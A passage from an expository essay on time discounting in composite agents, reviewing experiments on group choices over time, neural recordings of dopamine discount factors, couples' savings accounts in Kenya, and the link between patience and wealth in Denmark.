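Fedus and colleagues' reason for mixing discount factors is also a reason to update the weights. An agent that survives each step with probability β should discount by β, and if it doesn't know this probability, it should average over the possibilities. In their model, the level of risk is drawn at random at the start of each episode and then stays fixed, so surviving is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the agent initially considers survival probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 equally likely. After it has survived ten steps, Bayes' rule gives the higher one a probability of 85%, which is also the patient subagent's weight under the updating rule. An agent with fixed weights ignores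 this evidence. This argument doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because the passage of time isn't evidence that Bob's impatience was mistaken.

Moghimi and colleagues also simulated an investor who could buy one goal halfway through or a more expensive one at the end. Even when the later goal was worth twice as much, an investor with hyperbolic discounting was much more likely to buy the early one than an investor with exponential discounting was. Both followed consistent plans, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent save.

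The Atari experiment corresponds to the running example's common consumption, where the subagents disagree only about timing, whereas with work and play each objective rewards a different action. Fedus and colleagues mention that Burda and colleagues (2018) gave a game-playing agent separate discount factors for points in the game and for an internal reward. That setup is closer to Pitis's case, but its purpose was to help with games that are hard to explore, not to test whether the agent would keep to its plans.

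## Experiments on groups that decide over time

Economists have used experiments to study two questions that the theorems leave open: whether people would combine different discount factors by adding up utilities, and whether real groups drop their plans. In some experiments, the experimenter assigns each participant a discount factor by setting what later payments are worth. In others, participants use their own time preferences, which may not be exponential.

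### Choosing for other people

Jackson and Yariv asked 60 subjects in Los Angeles to act as planners for groups of three. Each planner made 38 choices between payment streams that all three members would share. Each choice determined another subject's earnings but did not affect the planner's own. To give the members known discount factors, Jackson and Yariv used tokens whose colours stood for dates. For a member with a discount factor of 0.9, a token was worth 1 cent if its colour stood for the first date, 0.9 cents for the second and 0.81 cents for the third.

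In one pair of choices, the planner first chose between 105 tokens now and 160 next period, and then between the same two rewards a period later. The third member got 80 cents in every case.

| Reward | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
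| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total takes the 105 if it is available now but waits for the 160 if both rewards are delayed by one period. The theorem predicts this present bias for a weighted sum.

Jackson and Yariv classified three quarters of the 60 planners as present-biased and only one as time-consistent, by which they mean stationary. The others were future-biased or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. A planner could be classified as present-biased without switching in all three of the experiment's pairs of this kind. In the pair above, more than a third of the planners took the 105 now but waited in the delayed version.

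Few planners were consistent, partly because Jackson and Yariv picked rewards for which maximising the total leads to a switch. But a planner who always sided with the same member would have been consistent in every pair, so the result shows that almost no planner did this.

Many planners also cared about equality, which can work against present bias. In both choices above, the later reward makes the members' payoffs more unequal, so a planner who cared only about equality would take the 105 each time. Jackson and Yariv fitted a formula that adds up the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for their standard deviation. Just under a third of the planners chose as if the penalty were zero. Most of the others applied a small penalty, but between 15% and 25% of all planners cared mainly about equality. With a separate penalty for each planner, the formula matches 82% of choices, while random guessing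 would match 50%.

All the choices took place in a single session, so the experiment tests stationarity but cannot show whether planners abandon their plans. In the main sessions, planners saw only the members' payoffs and in effect chose how to divide money among three people. Planners who saw tokens and discount factors instead of payoffs made much the same choices. If a planner had returned before the second date, she would have had no reason to switch, because the tokens would have been worth the same number of cents. Fixed token values correspond to constant weights on lifetime utility, and Millner and Heal showed that such weights are time-consistent.

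The experiment adds evidence that most people who choose for a group take several members into account, and that their choices are then present-biased. The theorem is proved mathematically, so it doesn't need experimental support. Jackson and Yariv also mention, without giving figures, that voting cycles were common in additional sessions where subjects voted on the streams.

### Keeping to a plan

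To test whether a group abandons its plans, an experimenter has to ask it to make the same decision twice. Chaudhry and Hussain's *Fickle groups* (2024) did this with 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers divided household visits between a day one week away and a day two weeks away, at 15 different exchange rates. At a rate of 1:0.8, for example, each visit on the first day meant 0.8 fewer on the second. The workers chose both alone and in randomly formed pairs, and made the same choices again when the first working day arrived. Each worker then had to carry out one of her 30 decisions, chosen at random.

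On the day itself, workers choosing alone assigned about 9% fewer visits to that day than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned 13% fewer. Pairs were therefore less consistent than individuals, although Chaudhry and Hussain's policy brief gives no margin of error for the difference.

Differences in the partners' discount rates helped explain how present-biased a pair was, as the theorem predicts, but the present bias of the more biased partner mattered most. The theorem's effect is probably too weak to explain the gap between pairs and individuals. In the running example, moving a choice one period away raises the one-period factor by less than 1%, and few pairs would differ as much in patience over a single week as the example's two subagents. Such a small change in the weight on next week would shift far fewer than 4% of the visits, unless each extra visit on the same day was hardly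 more tiring than the one before. A simpler explanation is that the partner who most wanted to put off the work often got her way.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (2013), Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon recruited 60 people in Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. Participants stated what sum at an earlier date would be as good as €100 four or eight weeks later. Randomly formed groups of five answered the same questions about €500, which they would share equally. Members announced their answers in four straw polls and then voted, and the median vote became the group's decision.

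Denant-Boemont and colleagues call an answer patient if the person or group would not accept less money to get it sooner. By this measure, 42% of individual answers and 81% of group answers were patient. Individuals also showed significant inconsistency between sessions, but groups did not.

Members moved towards patience during the straw polls, so the voting rule alone doesn't explain why the groups were so patient. If each member had independently voted for their private answer, the median vote would have been patient only about 36% of the time. The group's decision was more patient than a member's private answer in 54% of cases and less patient in 8%.

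The patient members largely controlled these groups. Of the members whose private answers were mostly patient, 78% agreed with more than four of their group's six decisions, but none of the impatient members did. This fits Jackson and Yariv's theorem that a consistent group must have the same discount factor as one of its members. Most groups behaved like their patient members, with a discount factor close to 1.

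Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a planner who combined the members' private answers, and found that this planner would have been inconsistent. They see this as a replication of Jackson and Yariv's result, but the members were already inconsistent by about the same amount, so the planner's inconsistency seems to have come from theirs. The members' only significant reversal was also to become about 3% more patient when the earlier date arrived, which is the opposite of present bias.

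The experiment was also unlikely to detect present bias in groups. It had only 12 groups, and most of them already gave the most patient answer possible, so their answers could not show more patience about distant rewards. Every payment came at least a day after the choice, which removed the temptation of an immediate reward.

Chaudhry and Hussain suggest that earlier studies reached different conclusions because those studies used money and groups, such as couples, that had not formed at random. The second reason doesn't apply to the Rennes groups. Money is a more plausible explanation, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it, whereas a day of household visits is tiring on that day. The straw polls may matter too, since they gave each group several chances to settle on the same simple answer.

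Both experiments may also understate present bias because participants knew that most of their choices would never take effect. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

### Paying the impatient player first

In theory, people with different discount factors can gain by letting the impatient one benefit first. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with 204 participants at Princeton. In each round, two players had to agree on who would get 6 points and who would get 1. If their actions didn't match, neither got anything. After each round, a player's game continued with a probability equal to her assigned discount factor, and only points earned before it ended counted. Players didn't know when their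 games had ended, so they went on choosing in blocks of 12 rounds. They could chat before each of the ten games but not during them.

The table shows what pairs did in the first 12 rounds of their last five games. In a trade, one player got the 6 points for the first few rounds and the other got them in every later round. The first-round failure rates come from the *Online Appendix for “Coordination with Differential Time Preferences”* (2024).

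| Discount factors | Participants | Pairs that took turns | Pairs that traded | Pairs that failed to match in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 42 | 53% | 19% | 14.0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 56 | 39% | 22% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 46 | 91% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 60 | 1% | 93% | 1.8% |

A small difference in patience seems to have helped players decide who should go first. When players with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.3 agreed to take turns, the less patient one went first in 85% of cases. Pairs with these factors failed in the first round half as often as equally impatient pairs (p = 0.043). But this evidence is fragile. Agranov and colleagues get a p-value of 0.129 when they use one average per session. Over all ten games, the first-round failure rates were 12.6% for equal pairs and 11.7% for unequal ones, and unequal pairs were slightly more likely to fail at least once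 in 12 rounds. Still, the first round matters most, since it carries 70% of the total weight for a player with a discount factor of 0.3. The small difference in patience had little effect on trading, since 19% of equally impatient pairs traded anyway.

The effect of a large difference is much clearer. Among pairs with factors of 0.9 and 0.3, 93% traded. The impatient player got the 6 points for three rounds in 70% of these trades and for two rounds in 29%. The expected points show why players might choose these lengths:

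| Plan | Impatient player (0.3) | Patient player (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns, impatient player first | 6.9 | 33.7 |
| Impatient player gets 6 for one round | 6.4 | 55.0 |
| Impatient player gets 6 for two rounds | 7.9 | 50.5 |
| Impatient player gets 6 for three rounds | 8.4 | 46.5 |

A one-round trade would leave the impatient player worse off than taking turns, while a trade of two or three rounds would leave both players better off. The third round lowers the patient player's score by 4 points and raises the impatient player's by less than half a point, so most patient players were more generous than they needed to be.

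These trades were easier to sustain than the bargain over a shared stock, where the impatient subagent eventually gains by breaking the agreement. Once the patient player's turn came, the impatient player could not gain by refusing to cooperate, because she would lose the 1 point she was due if there was a mismatch. She also had almost nothing at stake by the second block of 12 rounds, when the chance that her game was still going was less than one in a million. In 87% of pairs, the patient player got the 6 points in every round of that block.

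Patience can also help someone get a better deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each refusal delays payment. With the running example's discount factors and linear utility, the patient one gets 83% if it proposes first and 79% if the other does. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) tested a version in which each round of disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. The experiment randomly assigned subjects different time preferences and found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power.

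Patience was a weakness in the bargain over the shared stock because the stock runs down while the two sides disagree, and the patient side cares more about what will be left. In Rubinstein's model, patience is an advantage because both sides wait for the same sum, and waiting is harder on the impatient one.

### From groups of people to subagents

People in a group can influence one another's patience, which the models in the earlier sections rule out. Members of the Rennes groups who changed their votes after seeing other members' answers may have been persuaded or may have wanted to agree. The patient members' success is therefore weak evidence that a patient motive would prevail within one person, unless motives can also influence each other.

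The planners' concern for equality may not apply to subagents either. Most people think it matters if one person gets 6 cents and another gets 130, but it is less clear why an agent should care whether its motives are equally satisfied. The minority of planners who simply maximised the total are probably a better model of a composite agent with fixed weights.

Assigning discount factors to participants makes them more like the subagents in the theory, but it removes real delay. Jackson and Yariv's planners and Agranov and colleagues' players earned points or cents within a single session, so no one had to resist an immediate reward. The health workers did face real delays, but they were present-biased even when choosing alone, so their behaviour in pairs cannot show how consistent a group of exponential discounters would be.

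The results on trading are the most relevant to subagents that can negotiate, because they depend mainly on incentives that the experimenters controlled. They show that two people can find and carry out a trade across time when they can talk beforehand and neither gains by breaking the agreement. They don't show whether motives within one person can make such agreements.

The groups in these experiments had no growing stock to share, so the experiments don't directly test the conflict between investing and consuming. An experimenter could test it by giving the two players in each pair continuation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, a stock that grows by 10% each round, and a payoff equal to the logarithm of consumption. The models in the earlier sections predict how fast the stock would shrink if both players could draw on it, and how quickly the patient player's balance would outgrow the other's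 if each had a separate account.

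## Observations of brains, households and wealth

Researchers cannot assign discount factors to the parts of a single mind or ask those parts what their discount factors are, so they have to use brain recordings to find out whether a person contains subagents with different ones. Couples and populations are easier to study because their members can answer questions and leave records of what they save.

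### One valuation or two

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, claimed to have found two brain systems involved in choosing between earlier and later rewards. Diagnostic Imaging's *Brain regions battle decision making dominance* describes the experiment. In a scanner, 14 volunteers chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, with a wait of two to six weeks for the larger ones. Parts of the limbic system linked to the brain's dopamine neurons were more active when one of the options was available immediately. The lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex were equally active at every delay. When volunteers chose the later reward, activity in these two areas was higher relative to the limbic areas. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the findings to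 thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes.

This looks like a mix described earlier, in which a subagent with a discount factor of 0.95 shares control with one that cares only about the present. Other researchers took up the idea. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, notes that scanning studies usually identify the "impatient system" from blocks of trials where an immediate reward is possible, and the "patient system" from blocks where every reward is delayed.

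That comparison could give the same result even if the brain had only one valuation. People value immediate rewards more, so any area that tracks how much a person values the options will be more active when one of them is immediate. A better test is whether the limbic areas also respond to the value of delayed rewards, because a subagent that cared only about the present would be indifferent between $20 in a month and $40 in a month.

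In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher published evidence for a single valuation. According to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*, their study of 10 people suggested that the brain explicitly represents the subjective value of potential rewards. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification by allowing decision makers to focus on future events* reports that several studies have found the discounted value of later rewards in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These findings make both areas, which receive dopamine, poor candidates for a system that ignores the future.

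A single final valuation doesn't rule out subagents, though. If the brain added a patient part's valuation to an impatient part's before the signal reached the striatum, the striatum would show only the sum. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reported in 2012 that researchers still disagreed about what each region contributes to choices over time.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

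Recordings from single cells give more detail. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or receives. When a mouse smells an odor that predicts water, the neuron's response should therefore reflect the water's value, discounted for the wait.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice with four smells that predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest wait, while others responded gradually less as the wait grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A discount factor one standard deviation below the average would reduce the value of water 3.75 seconds away to 2% of its immediate value, while a factor one standard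 deviation above would reduce it to 38%.

An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. An earlier study had found the opposite, but Masset and colleagues argue that it was probably mistaken because it used responses to unexpected rewards as its measure of zero delay. They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which a virtual corridor moved past the mouse until a reward arrived. The neurons' estimated discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the cell and not only on the task.

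Animals, by contrast, often discount hyperbolically. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes an experiment in which monkeys valued a reward after 4, 8 and 16 seconds about 25%, 50% and 75% less than one after 2 seconds. The implied discount factor per second rises from 0.87 between 2 and 4 seconds to 0.90 between 4 and 8, and 0.92 between 8 and 16.

Averaging over exponential neurons would produce the same kind of rise. Suppose the mouse neurons' discount factors follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If D(t) is the average of β^t across the neurons, then

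$$\frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)}=\frac{a+t}{a+b+t}$$

With a = b = 1, the factors are spread evenly and D(t) is the hyperbola 1/(1 + t) from the section on theorems. The mean and standard deviation of the recorded neurons correspond to a = 2.57 and b = 2.02. The one-second factor then rises from 0.56 at the start to 0.64 after one second and 0.85 after nine. Water ten seconds away keeps 5.3% of its value, compared with 0.3% for a single neuron with the average factor. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had already built a learning model on this principle in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. Their agent consists of many "micro-agents", each with its own exponential discount factor, and as a whole it discounts hyperbolically.

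It is less clear that the neurons are subagents in the theory's sense. Masset and colleagues show that a set of different discount factors can also encode when rewards will arrive. Suppose one unit has a discount factor of 0.95 and encodes a coming reward's value as 5.99, while another has a factor of 0.80 and encodes it as 1.07. For a reward t periods away, the ratio of the two values is (0.95/0.80)^t whatever the reward's size, so a ratio of 5.6 means a wait of ten periods. Given that delay, either value implies that the reward is worth 10 before discounting. An animal that knows both the size and the delay can discount in any way, including exponentially. In simulations, a network that received values under several discount factors learned to output hyperbolic values. Masset and colleagues could also work out the delay to the water from the mouse neurons' responses.

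On this reading, the neurons provide information and have no conflicting interests. Their discount factors did not correlate with how the mice licked in anticipation of the water, the study's measure of behavioural discounting. The short time scale also makes it hard to explain saving with these neurons. Even a neuron with a discount factor of 0.77 per second would value a reward one minute away at less than a millionth of its immediate value.

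Work on rats comes closer to identifying separate parts. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that the time horizons of dopamine signals shorten from the ventral to the dorsolateral striatum. These regions could in principle favour different choices, but a difference in horizon doesn't show that they do.

### Couples who disagree about saving

In a couple, the subagents certainly exist. Schaner (2015), in *Do Opposites Detract?*, measured the discount factors of husbands and wives in rural Kenya and offered each couple joint and individual bank accounts at randomly assigned interest rates. To get the highest return, a couple would save wherever its money earned the most. Couples with similar discount factors responded strongly to the difference in rates and were less likely to use costly individual accounts. Couples with less similar discount factors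 did not respond to the difference, and they gave up significantly more interest.

Schaner argues in *Intrahousehold Preference Heterogeneity, Commitment, and Strategic Savings* that spouses who cannot make binding agreements use private accounts to control when the household spends. This can be worth the cost. In the running example, the patient subagent's own return on saving under open access was −11%, so it would do better with a private account that paid no interest.

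Some spouses may use individual accounts to hide money. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Strategic Household Savings in Kenya* (2014) reports that couples who knew little about each other's finances were more likely to save in individual accounts. But this lack of knowledge was uncorrelated with differences in patience, so it does not explain why poorly matched couples lost more interest on their savings.

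Schaner randomised the interest rates but not who married whom, so couples poorly matched in patience may also differ from others in income, access to credit or how well they get along. The measured gap in patience between two spouses also contains the errors in both their answers. Random errors would put some couples in the wrong group and make the effect look smaller than it is. But if people who misunderstood the questions about patience also misunderstood the accounts, the errors could create an apparent effect where there was none.

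Lost interest is evidence of inefficiency, which is different from time inconsistency. A patient wife who keeps her savings in a low-interest private account, as she planned to, loses interest but is not inconsistent. *Consume now or later?* (Adams, Cherchye, De Rock and Verriest 2014) looks for inconsistency in ordinary spending with revealed-preference tests, which check whether any stable preferences could account for a set of choices. If a couple's spending fails the test for one consistent person but passes it for two consistent people deciding together, their inconsistency may come from how they combine their preferences, though passing doesn't prove this.

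A couple might also abandon its plans for reasons other than mixed discount factors. *Time‐Consistent Individuals, Time‐Inconsistent Households* (Hertzberg, 2024) models a household whose members discount exponentially, share their wealth and care about each other less than about themselves. Each member spends too much on private goods because the others bear part of the cost, so the household saves too little and is time-inconsistent. Separate savings don't solve the problem, because members can still make voluntary transfers to one another or contribute to shared goods, and so one member's savings still benefit the others.

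Time inconsistency in Hertzberg's model comes from imperfect altruism, so it should affect even equally patient couples. A researcher would need to know how each partner discounts the future and how much each cares about the other's spending before attributing a couple's inconsistency to a difference in patience.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

A country with secure property rights resembles the model of separate accounts, in which the most patient subagent eventually owns nearly everything. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) compared the patience of 3,620 Danes with official records of their wealth. The participants were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen as children.

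In an online experiment in 2015, each participant was given ten blocks of money, worth about $4 each and due in eight weeks. They could postpone any number of the blocks by another eight weeks for interest of 5% to 25%. Epper and colleagues measured patience as the average share of the blocks that a participant postponed over five such choices.

The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third, and the gap was stable from 2001 to 2015. Expected wealth was 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) higher at the highest patience score than at the lowest, a difference of roughly half the median wealth. Patience was as strongly associated with wealth as education was, and about half as strongly as parents' wealth was.

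The table shows how the difference in wealth rank between participants with the lowest and highest patience scores changes with the sample and the controls. The full set of controls includes education, income, school grades, risk aversion, family circumstances, parents' wealth and the participant's own wealth at 18.

| Sample and controls | People | Difference in percentiles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
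| Everyone, no controls | 3,620 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Everyone, controlling for education | 3,620 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Everyone, full controls | 3,552 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Little cash, full controls | 1,353 | −1.4 | 2.3 |
| More cash, full controls | 2,157 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| More cash, also controlling for interest rates and shares | 2,157 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

Income explains part of the association. Patient people start lower in the income distribution but overtake the others, and by 40 they are about seven percentiles higher. Education accounts for nearly all of this difference. Inheritance seems to matter less, because the association is much the same among people whose parents are both alive, although living parents can still give their children money.

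"Little cash" in the table means liquid assets worth less than a month's disposable income. Epper and colleagues use this as a sign that a person cannot easily borrow. Patience makes no measurable difference in this group, which fits Becker's model, in which impatient people cannot borrow once their capital is gone. But this result is partly due to how the group was chosen, because selecting people with little cash also selects people with little wealth, which leaves less variation in wealth for patience to explain.

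Wealth might also cause patience, since someone with savings can more easily wait for a payment. Epper and colleagues addressed this with a 1973 survey in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 chose between jobs. Those who preferred four years of very low salary followed by a very high one ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth in 2001 than those who preferred an average salary from the start. Controlling for education, income and early wealth reduced the gap to 3.2 percentiles (standard error 1.5). The survey makes it less likely that the association arises because wealth makes people patient, but a question about salaries may measure ambition as much as patience.

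### How far the patient are from owning everything

The richest tenth of Danes own between 50% and 80% of the country's wealth, depending on how wealth is defined, but patience only weakly predicts who they are. The most patient third rank on average 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient third in wealth, which means that a random member of the most patient third is richer than a random member of the least patient third only about 56% of the time. If the patient owned everything, the figure would be close to 100%. Patience alone accounts for about 1% of the variation in wealth rank.

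Measurement error makes the association between patience and wealth look weaker than it is, but even a large correction would leave it weak. If three-quarters of the variation in measured patience were random noise, true patience would still account for less than 5% of the variation in wealth rank.

The estimated discount rates are more doubtful than the ranking of people by patience. Epper and colleagues' estimates average between 39% and 51% a year, and someone who discounted at such rates would have little reason to save at a bank's interest rate. The standard deviation across people is roughly 50 percentage points. If two people's rates differed by that much, and they had logarithmic utility and no wages, the ratio between their account balances would grow more than a hundredfold in ten years. In the data, a difference of one standard deviation is associated with a wealth difference of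 only 39,000 to 47,000 kroner. Epper and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with small sums produce discount rates far above those in models of the whole economy, and they rely on people's ranking.

The participants were also about 37 years old, which gave their savings less than 20 years to diverge, and most of them had wages to live on. In the life-cycle model that Epper and colleagues use, patient people are wealthier than impatient ones at every age, but everyone has spent all their wealth by the time they die. Their result supports the model's prediction about saving, but it cannot show what would happen to families, or subagents, that kept separate accounts forever.

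Some details do fit the idea that small differences in saving accumulate. The wealth gap between patient and impatient participants widened between the ages of 18 and 40. Patience also mattered more at higher levels of wealth. At the 95th percentile, moving from the lowest patience score to the highest was associated with an extra 615,000 kroner, nearly three times the average effect.

Patience predicts much more when researchers compare countries. Pakhnin cites work by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues on 76 countries, in which average patience accounts for about 40% of the variation in income per person. A study of 89 countries by Hübner and Vannoorenberghe gives a similar figure. Pakhnin treats the relationship as causal, but people in rich and stable countries may be more willing to wait because they have more reason to expect a later payment to arrive.

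The 40% also doesn't mean that patience affects countries more strongly than people, because a national average cancels out most of the luck and measurement error in individual lives, and whatever remains explains a larger share of the differences. Averaging also removes most of the variation in patience. In a survey of 80,000 people that Pakhnin also cites, 86.5% of that variation was between people in the same country.
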